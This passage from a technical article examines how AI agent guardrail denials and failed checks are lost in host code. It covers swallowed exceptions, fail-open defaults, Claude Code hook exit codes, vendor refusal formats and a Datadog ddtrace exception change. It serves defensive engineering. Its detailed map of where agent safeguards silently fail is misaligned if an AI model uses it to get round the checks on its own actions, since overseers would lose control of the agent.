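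The 92% figure is the share of disasters that involved bad error handling. The share of badly handled errors that led to disaster could be tiny, but the study can't measure it because the researchers started from failures and never saw the errors that programs handled well or ignored without consequence. The failures were also mostly outages and lost data in distributed systems, not breaches of a security check.

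### How common careless handlers are

Aspirator, the tool with the five empty handlers, gives a rough idea of how often programmers write them. It scans Java programs for handlers that are empty or only log the error, contain a note such as "TODO", or catch many kinds of exception and then shut the program down. Yuan and colleagues ran it on nine systems with 36,745 handlers. They judged 121 to be bugs and 379 to be bad practice, about 1.4% of the total. Of these 500 handlers, 455 ignored the error.

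The rate was about 3.1% in CloudStack but 0.1% in Cassandra, where most handlers pass the exception up to top-level functions. Cassandra also had the fewest catastrophic failures in the random sample: 2 of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. Better handlers may be part of the reason, but Cassandra also has no central server whose loss would stop the whole system.

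Of 171 cases the researchers reported, developers confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

The true share of handlers that ignore errors is probably higher than 1.4%, because the researchers set Aspirator to skip missing-file errors and anything that happened while a program was shutting down. It also skips an empty handler if the code just after it checks whether the step worked, which is sensible because the program then does deal with the error. It flags a catch-all handler only if the handler also shuts the program down, ignores the error or contains a "TODO", so the figure doesn't measure how common catch-all handlers are. In a 2007 study that Yuan and colleagues cite, Fu and Ryder found a significant number of empty handlers in many Java programs but did not look at whether they had caused failures.

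Even a low rate matters for an agent, because one bad handler anywhere between the guardrail and the top of the program is enough to lose a denial. If each of 20 handlers on that route had an independent 1.4% chance of ignoring what it caught, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%. This illustrates how small rates add up, but it is not an estimate, because handlers in one program are not independent and many would not catch that type of exception at all.

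Neither Aspirator nor EPEX can read Python, but applying their rules by hand to the three payment programs shows how much a count depends on the definition behind it:

| Payment program | Aspirator's rule | EPEX's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: logs the denial, then pays | warns, because the handler only logs | accepts, because logging counts as handling |
| B: logs the denial, then queues a retry | accepts, because the handler does more than log | accepts, because logging counts as handling |
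| C: never reads the denial, then pays | accepts, because there is no exception | warns, if the program goes on to report success |

Neither rule flags Version B, although its retry queue may send the refused payment later. Finding that fault requires knowing what the queue does and what the exception meant. General bug-finding tools lack both pieces of information, which is one reason to study agent code separately, as Weng and colleagues did in 2026.

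### How catalogues classify these mistakes

Security teams classify flaws using MITRE's CWE catalogue, and three of its entries cover most of the cases above. CWE-636, failing open, fits the OpenSSL and GnuTLS flaws. CWE-252, "Unchecked Return Value", fits Trillian and version C. CWE-390, "Detection of Error Condition Without Action", fits HBase's log-only handler and, more loosely, version A.

The fit is loose because CWE-390 is about a program that detects an error and does nothing, and a denial isn't an error. None of these three entries specifically covers a program that receives a valid refusal and proceeds. Anyone searching vulnerability records for swallowed denials will therefore have to look under several labels and read each record to filter out many unrelated flaws.

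In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its well-known list of the main risks to web applications. The category ranks tenth (A10) in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) and covers improper error handling, logical errors and failing open, among other things.

A10 is too broad to measure how often programs fail open. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists its 24 weaknesses, which include CWE-636, CWE-252, CWE-390 and CWE-396 (catching generic exceptions), but also division by zero, error messages that leak sensitive information, and the lack of a custom error page. An application that lacks a custom error page could therefore count towards A10, as could one that makes a payment after a guardrail has refused it. The broadest member, CWE-703, covers any product that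 "does not properly anticipate or handle exceptional conditions that rarely occur during normal operation". A busy guardrail may deny something every few minutes, so its denials might not fit even that description.

Individual vulnerability records won't give a count for A10 either, because MITRE forbids labeling a vulnerability with the category itself and tells people to use one of the specific weaknesses. MITRE also plans to work with OWASP on the list, because some entries are too general to be useful as labels.

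OWASP's data, unlike a list of CVEs, include the number of applications tested. Security companies and other contributors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications. For each weakness, OWASP counts the applications in which testers found it at least once, so an application with 4,000 unchecked return values counts the same as one with four. This is a sensible way to measure how widespread a weakness is, but it does not show how many places in a single program could lose a guardrail's block decision, or whether the weakness harmed anyone.

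OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically, so it fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners to catch risks that the tests miss. OWASP seems to have chosen A10 from the data, since it links the survey to two other categories, software supply chains and logging.

Judging by ZAP, a free scanner for web applications, automated tests cover little of what matters for a refusal. ZAP's *Alert Tag* page for A10 lists five alerts, all for problems caused by unusual input: two for memory and text-formatting errors, one for numbers that grow too large, and two for inputs or data structures that refer back to themselves or expand without limit. To find a swallowed denial, a scanner would have to make the application's own check refuse an action and then test whether the action happened anyway.

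## What the documentation and code of agent frameworks show

Most developers install a guardrail library or send their traffic through a vendor's service, so the vendor decides whether a denial arrives as an exception, a field, a sentence of text or a number. Readers can usually work out from the vendor's documentation what happens when a developer writes no code to handle a denial.

### OpenAI's tripwires

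OpenAI has two products with guardrails: the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and the Guardrails library, which replaces the client code that an application uses to call a model. Both signal a violation with a *tripwire*, which raises an exception by default. In the Guardrails library, that exception is `GuardrailTripwireTriggered`, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*.

If the host code doesn't catch that exception, the program stops. The sample program in OpenAI's *Quickstart* demonstrates this by accident. It has a handler for `GuardrailTripwireTriggered` but never imports that name. Python looks up the name only when an exception reaches the handler, so the sample works until a guardrail blocks something, then crashes with an unrelated error instead of continuing.

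A developer can turn the exception off by adding `suppress_tripwire=True` to a call. The call then returns a response as usual, along with a list of guardrail results, and the application has to check the `tripwire_triggered` field in each one. OpenAI presents this as a way to handle violations manually, and its example prints a line for each violation. Code that ignores the list, or that only prints the violations as the example does and then uses the reply, behaves like version C of the payment program.

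An exception can also arrive after the agent has already run tools. Arcjet, a company with a competing product, points out that the Agents SDK starts the agent and its input guardrail at the same time by default. A developer can make the agent wait for the guardrail by setting `runInParallel` to false, which is the right choice for an agent that makes payments. OpenAI recommends waiting when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work".

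Some agents in a system may have no guardrail. As of November 2026, input guardrails in the Agents SDK run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. In a chain where one agent reads invoices, a second pays them, and a third produces the final output, neither kind of guardrail runs for the agent that pays. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

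A guardrail on a tool can allow a call, raise an exception, or reject the call and send the model a message instead. OpenAI's ready-made `GuardrailAgent` rejects the call by default, which OpenAI says lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. The model receives the denial as text, but only after the SDK has blocked the tool from running.

The SDK's approval feature is the only OpenAI mechanism here that requires the application to act before a tool can run. If a developer marks a tool as needing approval, a call to that tool pauses the run and returns an *interruption* to the application. The tool runs only after the application approves the interruption and resumes the run. If the application ignores the interruption, the tool doesn't run, which is what the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults requires. However, OpenAI's sample code loops through the interruptions and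 approves them all without asking anyone. The code is only a demonstration, but a developer who copies it into a product will have a review step that approves every call.

### Refusals that look like replies

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for writing *rails*, rules about what may go into and come out of a model. By default, its built-in rails signal a block with a predefined refusal message, according to NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling*, as of October 2026. The application receives this message where it would normally receive the model's answer.

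This works well in a chat window, because the rail has withheld the blocked text and a person reads the refusal. It works less well when a program uses the reply as data. Suppose the invoice agent asks a model whether a supplier's email looks fraudulent and pays unless the answer is "yes". If something in the email triggers a rail, the agent receives a refusal and pays the invoice, because the refusal isn't "yes".

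The `enable_rails_exceptions` setting makes NeMo return a message whose `role` field contains the word "exception", with the details in another field. This doesn't raise a Python exception, so a `try`/`except` block won't catch it and the application has to test the field. NVIDIA's sample tests it inside a `try` block whose handler is for other errors. The fraud check would still let the payment through with this setting on, because the exception message isn't "yes" either. Rails also use different exception types, so an application that checks for only one, such as `InputRailException`, will miss a denial from the jailbreak detector.

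As of November 2026, AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says that when a guardrail blocks content in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, the response contains the developer's chosen refusal text in an ordinary assistant message. The response's `stopReason` field is set to `guardrail_intervened`. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine possible values for that field, including `end_turn` for a normal ending and `tool_use` for a tool call. An agent loop that tests only for `tool_use` will treat a refusal as the model's final answer.

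Code that does test for `guardrail_intervened` can't tell from that value alone whether a guardrail blocked a reply or only masked part of it, because Bedrock returns the same value for both. A reply in which the guardrail has replaced a customer's name with `{NAME}` is still usable. To tell masking from blocking, the application has to turn on tracing, but the trace contains the original name. AWS therefore warns developers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of their ordinary logs. Without tracing, developers must either discard usable replies or sometimes mistake a refusal for an answer.

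A guardrail attached to a Converse request doesn't evaluate tool-call arguments or tool results, which is a larger gap for a payment agent. If the model proposes a payment to a fraudster, the guardrail doesn't examine the payee or the amount. Handling `stopReason` carefully doesn't help, because the guardrail issues no denial in this case. The developer needs a separate check on the tool call.

Azure's content filter reports blocked prompts and filtered replies differently. In Microsoft's November 2025 documentation, a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, which client libraries commonly turn into an exception. A filtered reply arrives with the success code 200, usually without any content, and its `finish_reason` field contains `content_filter`. The April 2026 version describes the same behavior. Developers who test only with a forbidden prompt will see an error and may never write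 code to handle a filtered reply.

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, has a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers. How the gateway reports a guardrail's intervention depends on the caller. *Review Blocked Requests*, which describes a preview version as of November 2026, says that a person using a chat client receives the refusal as an ordinary reply. An agent receives an HTTP 403 error with the code `guardrail_intervened`, even if the guardrail only masked part of the output, and the agent's runtime records the turn as failed.

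This would fix the fraud check above, since the program would receive an error instead of a sentence that isn't "yes". But a call that doesn't carry an agent identity, including one from a developer's own application code, still gets the ordinary reply.

Streaming weakens the arrangement too. When a model's reply arrives piece by piece, the gateway has already reported success before a guardrail blocks a later sentence. It can no longer return an error, so Redpanda sends the refusal to the agent as part of the stream. AISIX, another gateway, holds streamed text back until an enforcing guardrail has checked it, which presumably makes the user wait longer for the first words. If the guardrail blocks the text, AISIX normally drops the held text and ends the stream with an error, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, its November 2026 documentation.

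### Exit codes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Developers can add *hooks*, often short scripts, that Claude Code runs at fixed points in its work. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can deny it, so the hook is the guardrail and Claude Code is the host code.

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention 0 means success. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, as of November 2026, Claude Code blocks a tool call if the hook exits with 2. If the hook exits with 0 and prints nothing, the call continues to the normal permission checks. Any other exit code is normally a "non-blocking error", so the developer sees a notice and the call goes ahead.

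A hook that exits with code 1 doesn't block the command, even though most programs use that code to report failure. Python exits with 1 when nothing catches an exception, so a hook that raises an uncaught exception to deny a command will still let it run. An uncaught exception was the safe outcome in the payment programs, but here it amounts to a warning. For this reason, Anthropic says policy hooks should use exit code 2.

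A hook can also print its decision as JSON. If the printed decision and the exit code conflict, Claude Code follows the one that denies the action, provided it can read the denial. A valid printed denial counts even if the script exits with 1, and a printed approval can't override exit code 2.

The script itself can lose a denial before Claude Code receives anything. A shell script normally exits with the code of its last command:

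```bash
./policy-check.sh      # exits 2 to deny
./upload-metrics.sh    # exits 0
```

If the check denies the tool call but the upload after it succeeds, the script exits with 0 instead of the check's code. Anthropic prevents this in its example by adding `|| exit $?` after the check, which ends the script with the check's code if that code is nonzero. Somebody can easily introduce this bug months later by adding a seemingly harmless logging line to the end of a working hook.

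Hooks can also be web services, which use the opposite convention from Redpanda's gateway. If a policy server answers a hook request with HTTP 403, Claude Code treats the request as failed and runs the tool by default. To deny the call, the server has to return a success status and put the denial in the response body. A team that connects an existing policy server to Claude Code could easily get this wrong, because 403 is the standard web code for "forbidden".

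In Claude Code, a hook that exits with code 2 doesn't always block the action. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool does, so exit code 2 only passes a message to the model. Claude Code ignores the exit code for the `PermissionRequest` event, where a hook has to print its denial instead. Anthropic calls the filter that decides which commands trigger a hook "best-effort" and recommends the separate permission system for hard rules.

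### Exceptions that a framework absorbs

In version A of the payment program, a developer wrote the handler that swallowed the denial. A framework can have such a handler built in, so the denial can disappear even if the application's own code has no `try` block.

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has *callbacks*, which are functions that it calls when something happens, such as a tool starting. Developers mostly use them for logging and monitoring. They also look like a convenient place for a guardrail, because LangChain calls `on_tool_start` before it runs the tool. But if a callback raises an exception, LangChain by default logs a warning and carries on. The setting that controls this is `raise_error`, and the current reference page, LangChain's *raise_error*, still gives its default as `False`. A developer who wants a callback to block tools has to change it:

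```python
class PaymentGuard(BaseCallbackHandler):
    raise_error = True                # the default is False

    def on_tool_start(self, serialized, input_str, **kwargs):
        guardrail.check(input_str)    # raises an exception to deny
```

Without the second line, every denial from this guardrail is only logged, and every payment goes out. The default is wrong for a guardrail, though it makes sense for monitoring, since an agent shouldn't stop because its logging service is down. Nothing in the callback's own code shows the difference. Mend's guardrail library can instead connect to LangChain through *middleware*, code that runs around a model or tool call.

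Frameworks can also have a built-in catch-all handler that reports tool errors to the model as text. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, this handler is `default_tool_error_function`. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a guide to adding Arcjet's checks to that SDK, warns developers not to raise exceptions from a tool guardrail, because either the exception halts the run or this function swallows it. Arcjet's own code rejects the call instead, and the tool doesn't run.

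Whether the payment can still go through after the exception is caught depends on where the exception was raised. If the check is inside the payment tool, just before `send`, the exception stops the payment, as on version B's first attempt, and the model gets a misleading message about a tool error. In LangChain's case, the exception comes from a callback that runs alongside the tool, so the tool can still run after the exception is caught. Turning exceptions into text is therefore much less dangerous than swallowing them in a callback, though the model may keep trying if the message suggests a technical fault.

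Some guardrail libraries use the same exception type for denials and other errors. The documentation for ai-tool-guard, a library that checks tool calls, describes one exception type, `ToolGuardError`, for everything from a policy denial to a rate limit, with a separate code for the reason. The code `output-blocked` means that the tool has already run and the library has withheld its result. If that tool made a payment, host code that reports every `ToolGuardError` as a blocked action would wrongly tell the user that the payment hadn't happened.

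ai-tool-guard is written for TypeScript, so its developers couldn't guard against careless handlers as Datadog could in Python, by choosing an exception type that `except Exception` doesn't catch. A JavaScript or TypeScript `catch` block catches every exception, so the handler has to check what it caught and rethrow anything it isn't meant to handle. The library's examples mostly do this.

### What happens when the check fails

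OpenAI's Guardrails library raises an exception when a guardrail finds a violation, but if a guardrail can't run, the library by default continues and sets `tripwire_triggered` to `False`. The *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. A typo in the guardrail's configuration could therefore switch off the check for every request, and an application that reads only this field would find no violations. To get an exception for failed checks, developers have to set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`.

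OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict setting "fail-secure", and Mend uses the same names. In the 1975 design principle, *fail-safe* means nearly the opposite. A developer who knows the older meaning might well keep the default, believing that a broken guardrail would block requests.

Mend's library keeps more information when it continues after a guardrail error. According to Mend's documentation, the result includes the original exception and has `enforcement_triggered` set to false, because Mend doesn't count such an error as a safety violation. The `execution_failed` field distinguishes an unchecked request from one that passed.

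Azure has a similar field in a less obvious place. If its content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response has the success code 200 and, in Microsoft's example, an ordinary `finish_reason`. The only sign is an error inside the `content_filter_result` object, with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that correctly handles both of Azure's denial signals will still accept this reply as filtered text.

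Claude Code also proceeds by default on most events if a hook crashes, times out or never starts. A script hook that runs before a tool call has ten minutes to finish. If it doesn't, Claude Code discards its output and moves on to the normal permission checks. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes a bug report in which a project's folder name contained a space and the path was unquoted. Eleven `PreToolUse` hooks failed to start, 6,865 times in one session, and the tool calls went ahead each time. The scripts worked when run by hand. The report doesn't establish how many of those calls the hooks would have denied, or whether any did harm.

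Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, a developer can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a failed script or web hook stops the action. To test this, Anthropic suggests leaving the script missing, asking for a harmless command such as `ls`, and checking whether Claude Code blocks it. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background or hooks that fire when Claude tries to finish. In the second case, blocking would send the model back to work, and the model can't repair a broken hook.

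Claude Code's default response to a failed hook can change for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. On a Windows computer without the command-line program Git Bash, some failed hooks block the tool call. If the developer later installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, the same failure lets the call through. Setting `onFailure` explicitly prevents this change.

Redpanda's gateway fails closed, rejecting a request with HTTP 502 if it can't finish a guardrail check. A denial returns 403 instead, so the status code distinguishes the two. This applies only to model providers other than Bedrock, which runs the guardrail itself.

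AISIX used to let a request through by default if its input guardrail couldn't reach the service that does the checking. Version 0.11.0 changed the default for `fail_open` from true to false, so the gateway now blocks the request. Upgrading doesn't change guardrails where `fail_open` was explicitly set to true. When one of these lets a request through unchecked, AISIX records a bypass reason, such as a timeout, with the request, according to *Guardrail Behavior*. An operator can then find most of the unchecked requests, though the documentation lists a few kinds of unreadable content that leave no such record.

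### Why vendors leave the response to developers

The vendors give reasonable grounds for letting developers choose what happens after a block. Microsoft calls the right response to filtered content "application specific". A chat service might show a polite message, whereas an invoice program should probably stop and tell a person. AISIX returns a blocked call to an outside tool as tool output marked with an error flag, so the agent can read the refusal and adapt. Redpanda sends chat clients a normal reply because the clients would otherwise report a transport error.

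These are good reasons for offering several signals, but weaker ones for continuing by default when the developer hasn't chosen anything. OpenAI's approval feature also leaves the choice to the application, but the tool waits until the application makes it. A separate argument about availability applies to failed checks, and it depends on how much harm an outage does compared with an unchecked request.

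Documentation can't show how deployed applications use these features, including how many programs set OpenAI's `suppress_tripwire` or check Microsoft's `content_filter_result`. Some companies also run old versions, so an AISIX gateway that hasn't been upgraded to 0.11.0 may still fail open. The table below therefore compares defaults, and its last column assumes that the developer has added no code to handle denials or failed checks.

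| Carrier and product | Default on denial | Default on check failure | If host code does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception: OpenAI Guardrails library | raises an exception | continues and reports no violation | a denial stops the program, but a failed check goes unnoticed |
| Flag: the same library with `suppress_tripwire=True` | returns a result with a true-or-false field | continues and reports no violation | the program uses the reply |
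| Result field: Mend library | depends on its enforcement settings | continues and sets `execution_failed` | an unchecked request continues |
| Pause: OpenAI Agents SDK approvals, November 2026 | the tool does not run | the run stays paused until the application decides | the tool does not run |
| Ordinary reply: NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, October 2026 | returns a refusal message | no default stated | the program treats the refusal as the answer |
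| Reply with a marker: Amazon Bedrock (AWS), November 2026 | returns refusal text and `guardrail_intervened` | no default stated | the program treats the refusal as the answer |
| HTTP error or marker: Azure (Microsoft), November 2025 | returns an error for a prompt, or `content_filter` for a reply | completes the request unfiltered | a blocked prompt causes an error, but unfiltered text looks normal |
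| HTTP error: Redpanda gateway, for agents, November 2026 preview | returns 403, except partway through a stream | returns 502, except with Bedrock | the agent's turn fails |
| Tool output with an error flag: AISIX, for calls to outside tools, version 0.11.0 | returns the refusal as tool output | blocks the call | a call denied in advance does not run, and the model reads the refusal |
| Exit code: Claude Code `PreToolUse` script (Anthropic), November 2026 | exit code 2 blocks the tool call | the call proceeds to the normal permission checks | Claude Code enforces exit code 2 itself |
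| Exception in a callback: LangChain | logs the exception and continues | logs the exception and continues | the tool runs |

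## A case report: Datadog changes the exception that carries a block

Datadog sells software that monitors other companies' programs. One of its products, AI Guard, checks an agent's prompts, model replies and tool calls. Python programs use it through Datadog's monitoring library, `ddtrace`. When AI Guard denies one of these and blocking is on, the library raises an `AIGuardAbortError` exception. In 2026, Datadog changed this exception so that a handler like the one in version A of the payment program would no longer catch it, but the change caused another problem in Datadog's own code.

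### How AI Guard came to raise exceptions

The Python version of AI Guard began as a technical preview. According to Datadog's early setup guide, *Get Started with AI Guard*, it returned a verdict by default and let the request continue. It raised an exception for a denial only if the company had enabled blocking in Datadog's settings and the programmer had passed `block=True` with the call. Otherwise, it returned the denial in a field named `action`, which the program could ignore, as version C does.

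Datadog later reversed the call's default. If the company's settings enable blocking, a call now raises the exception unless the programmer passes `block=False`. An environment variable added in version 4.8.0 can also turn the exception off for a whole program.

The exception can come from a line where the developer never asked for a check. Datadog's *Automatic Integrations* explains that the library can attach AI Guard to calls made through LangChain or through OpenAI's and Anthropic's client packages. A developer may have put `except Exception` around a model call years ago to handle network faults. Once someone turns on AI Guard, that handler also catches the exceptions it raises to block a call.

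### The change in version 4.9.0

Python arranges exception types in a tree. A handler catches the type it names and every type below it. The relevant part of the tree looks like this:

```text
BaseException
├── Exception
│   ├── ValueError
│   ├── OSError
│   │   └── TimeoutError
│   └── AIGuardAbortError       before ddtrace 4.9.0
├── KeyboardInterrupt           the user presses Control-C
├── SystemExit                  the program asks to exit
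├── GeneratorExit               a stream closes early
├── asyncio.CancelledError      something cancels a task
└── DDBlockException            Datadog's type for blocks
    └── AIGuardAbortError       from ddtrace 4.9.0
```

Before version 4.9.0, `AIGuardAbortError` was in the same branch of the exception hierarchy as errors for timeouts and bad values, so `except Exception` caught it too. Version 4.9.0 moved it to a separate branch. Datadog's release notes, *pypi ddtrace 4.9.0*, give two reasons. The change matches how another Datadog security product already signalled its blocks, and it stops a generic handler in customers' code "from silently swallowing a block".

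If version A uses AI Guard as its guardrail, the upgrade changes the outcome without any edit to version A:

| Step in version A | Before 4.9.0 | From 4.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guard denies the payment | raises `AIGuardAbortError` | raises `AIGuardAbortError` |
| `except Exception` | catches it and logs a warning | does not match, so the handler does not run |
| `send(payment)` | runs, and the money goes out | does not run |
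| Afterward | the program continues normally | the exception passes to the calling code |

The upgrade also stops version B from putting the refused payment in its retry queue, because the line that does so is inside the handler. Version C is unchanged because it receives its denial as a field.

The denial now stops the payment, but it may stop much else too. If nothing catches `AIGuardAbortError`, the agent fails, according to Datadog's *SDK*, the current guide for developers. One suspicious invoice could therefore keep an agent from processing the rest of the batch. Datadog tells developers to catch the exception by name, stop the request and return a safe response. For the invoice agent, that could look like this:

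```python
for payment in payments:
    try:
        guardrail.check(payment)
        send(payment)
    except AIGuardAbortError:
        hold_for_review(payment)
    except Exception as err:
        log.warning("payment step failed: %s", err)
```

Some existing programs probably handled blocks correctly with `except Exception`, for example by showing the user a polite refusal. After the upgrade, those programs crash on a block until somebody adds the named handler. Datadog listed the change under "Upgrade Notes", but a team that skips the notes will discover it when the first blocked request crashes their program.

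Datadog made the change despite this drawback, so it evidently considered swallowed blocks a real risk. The release notes include no example of a customer losing a block and no estimate of how often this happened. One vendor's decision is decent evidence that experienced people worry about this fault, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often the fault occurs.

### Blocked requests that disappeared from the monitoring

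Datadog's own code contained exception handlers of the kind it was worried about. On 10 June 2026, avara1986 opened a pull request, a proposed code change for colleagues to review, because blocked requests were missing from Datadog's monitoring screens. The affected agents used LangGraph, the framework LangChain 1.0 builds its agents on.

Datadog records a request as a *trace*, made up of *spans*, one for each step. The monitoring code has to mark each span as finished, and in the LangGraph code an `except Exception` handler did this when a step failed. `AIGuardAbortError` was no longer a subclass of `Exception`, so the handler didn't catch it. The span stayed open, and the whole trace was lost and didn't appear even on AI Guard's own screen.

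AI Guard still blocked these requests, but the traces a security team most needed were missing. The remaining traces would have made it look as though nobody had attacked the agent, so a team might well conclude that it was paying for a guardrail it didn't need.

The first repair changed five handlers from `except Exception` to `except BaseException`. The widened handlers caught the blocks, but they also recorded two ordinary events as errors. The first involves LangGraph's output, which arrives through a *generator*, a function that produces its results one at a time. If the program stops reading early and closes the generator, Python raises `GeneratorExit` inside it. The second occurs when a user disconnects and the server cancels the work, which makes Python raise `CancelledError`.

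The engineers then narrowed the handlers to name Datadog's block type and `Exception`:

| Why the step ended | `except Exception` | `except BaseException` | `except (DDBlockException, Exception)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| network fault | records an error | records an error | records an error |
| AI Guard block | loses the trace | records an error | records an error |
| stream closed early | handler does not run | wrongly records an error | handler does not run |
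| task cancelled | handler does not run | wrongly records an error | handler does not run |

The narrowed handler ignores `GeneratorExit`, which is raised when a stream is closed early. A program that stopped reading a LangGraph stream early, perhaps because the agent had paused for human approval, could therefore still leave a span open and lose its trace. Datadog fixed this separately in version 4.13.0 by finishing the main span whenever the stream shuts down. An early close should finish the span without recording an error, and neither `except Exception` nor `except BaseException` does both.

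During the review, a colleague asked avara1986 why the block exception was outside the `Exception` branch. The choice is unusual enough that an engineer at Datadog wanted an explanation, and customers' engineers have less reason to know about it.

Datadog's specialists, whose job is to wrap other people's programs without changing how they behave, had made related mistakes with other exceptions outside that branch. Datadog's *pypi ddtrace 3.11.4* mentions an integration with OpenAI's package that neither caught nor re-raised `CancelledError`. The 4.9.0 release stopped monitoring code for the Django web framework from recording routine cancellations as errors. Datadog's *pypi ddtrace 4.11.0rc4* describes a fix for an asynchronous generator wrapper that skipped clean-up code when a generator closed early.

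Datadog's customers have wrappers too, such as retry helpers, job schedulers and code that undoes a half-finished database change. Suppose the invoice agent locks an invoice while working on it and, if something goes wrong, releases the lock in an `except Exception` handler. After the upgrade, a denial skips that handler and the invoice stays locked. Releasing the lock in a `finally` block would prevent this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

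### Task cancellation and thread aborts

Python's own developers had made the same change in Python 3.8, released in 2019, when they moved `CancelledError` out of the `Exception` branch. Before then, if another part of the program cancelled a task in the middle of a web request, a catch-all handler meant for network faults could swallow the cancellation, and the task would keep running. Careful programmers prevented this by putting a separate handler above the general one to raise the cancellation again. Python 3.8 made that extra handler unnecessary.

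Microsoft's .NET platform went further with `ThreadAbortException`, which it used to stop a thread. A program could catch the exception, but .NET raised it again at the end of the handler, even if the handler caught every exception, unless the code cancelled the abort by calling `Thread.ResetAbort`. If a guardrail's denial worked like this, version A would catch it and log its warning, but the denial would be raised again before the program reached `send`.

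Python has no built-in exception that is automatically re-raised after code catches it, so Datadog couldn't just adopt that stronger mechanism. Modern .NET no longer supports thread aborts, which could interrupt a thread at almost any line and leave shared data half-changed. The automatic re-raise didn't cause that problem, and the objection is weaker for a guardrail because its exception comes from a known call.

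The cancellation precedent only partly supports Datadog's change. By convention, exceptions outside the `Exception` branch signal exits. Cancellation fits because a cancelled task is supposed to end, but a denied payment isn't obviously an exit, since the agent should skip that invoice and go on to the next one. A developer who follows the convention might put `except Exception` at the top of a long-running service to keep it running, and would be surprised when a refused tool call crashed the service.

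Datadog's early setup guide had two blocking verdicts. `DENY` meant that an interaction was unsafe and should not proceed, while `ABORT` meant that it was malicious and that the program should immediately end the entire agent workflow or web request. An exit-like exception suits `ABORT` very well and `DENY` less well, but `AIGuardAbortError` carried both. The current guide lists only `ALLOW` and `DENY`.

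Breaking the convention still seems worthwhile for an agent that can move money. A crash after a denial is annoying and visible, so somebody will probably add the missing handler, whereas a swallowed denial can easily go unnoticed. The case is weaker for a chatbot whose guardrail mainly catches rude replies, because an outage may well do more harm than the occasional insult.

### Ways to lose the block after the change

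The new exception type gets past `except Exception`, but two other common Python handlers, `except BaseException` and a bare `except:` with no type after it, catch every exception. If version A used either one, it would still log the denial and send the payment. Such a handler is safe if it raises the exception again after cleaning up. A check inside the payment function would not depend on how the calling code handles exceptions.

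The new type doesn't survive a `return` inside a `finally` block either. Here, a programmer wants to release a connection and return whatever result is available:

```python
def review(payment):
    result = None
    try:
        result = guardrail.check(payment)
    finally:
        release_connection()
        return result

review(payment)
send(payment)
```

When the guardrail denies the payment, `review` discards the exception and returns `None`, and the next line sends the money. PEP 765, a change to the Python language, addresses this pattern by making Python 3.14 and later issue a warning when compiling a `return`, `break` or `continue` that leaves a `finally` block. The code still runs, so the warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

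Exceptions also don't automatically pass from one task to another. If an agent starts the check as a background task in `asyncio`, Python's toolkit for running tasks side by side, Python stores the exception with that task and raises it when other code waits for the result. An agent that pays before waiting for the result sends the money before it receives the exception. If a developer runs several checks together with `asyncio.gather` and sets `return_exceptions=True`, Python puts any exceptions in the list of results, and a program that never inspects the list behaves like version C.

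An exception has to be converted to a message to pass between separate processes or services. For example, if AI Guard denies a call from a payment service, the service's web framework may turn the exception into an HTTP error. The agent that called the service then gets an ordinary exception from its HTTP client library, usually a subclass of `Exception`. A catch-all handler in the agent can swallow that exception, even if both programs run the new version of `ddtrace`.

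Datadog's settings can also remove the exception. In "Monitor only" mode, or when a programmer passes `block=False`, the library returns `DENY` in the `action` field and leaves the program to handle it. A program written and tested in blocking mode may not read that field. If it doesn't, and an operator later switches the policy to monitoring, every denied action will go ahead.

The exception type makes no difference if AI Guard never reaches a decision. Strands Agents' *Datadog AI Guard*, a guide to using the product with its agent framework, says the agent continues normally if the service is unreachable. The integration logs the failure only at debug level, which production systems often don't record. In Datadog's Node.js, Java and Ruby libraries, if the setting that enables AI Guard is left out, every check returns `ALLOW` without evaluating anything.

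The 4.9.0 release fixed a fault of this sort. If a Python file imported both Strands and Datadog's automatic monitoring, a conflict between them silently disabled the Strands hooks, which are the functions the guardrail uses to check the agent's work. Even a correct handler for `AIGuardAbortError` would never have run in that program, because the guardrail's checks were disabled.

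## A code study of 496 model calls in 40 AI agents

While Datadog's change concerned one company's guardrail, Weng and colleagues examined 40 popular open-source agents, including Gemini CLI, Skyvern and the coding agent Codex. In their combined 13.4 million lines of code, they found 496 *call sites*, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

These calls typically have the model write text or choose the next tool, and most are not guardrails. At 50 call sites in 17 of the agents, the model classifies or scores something and the program uses the result to decide what to do next. That group includes guardrails, but probably also calls that only check whether the last step worked. The study's percentages therefore describe how programs handle model replies in general. They still matter here because a guardrail that is itself a model returns its block decision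 as a reply, which the program has to read correctly.

Of the outputs the researchers traced, 48% either determine which code runs next or run as code themselves. Of those, 73% never reach a person, so people would often have no chance to catch a mistake.

### A contract written without the code

Listing the checks in a program doesn't show which ones are missing, so Weng and colleagues needed a separate account of what each call site ought to check, which they call its *expected contract*. It covers what must be true before the call, what the request must tell the model, and which replies the program may accept. Suppose the invoice agent asks a model whether an email looks fraudulent. The contract might require that the email isn't blank, that the request asks for "yes" or "no", and that the program stops if it gets any other reply.

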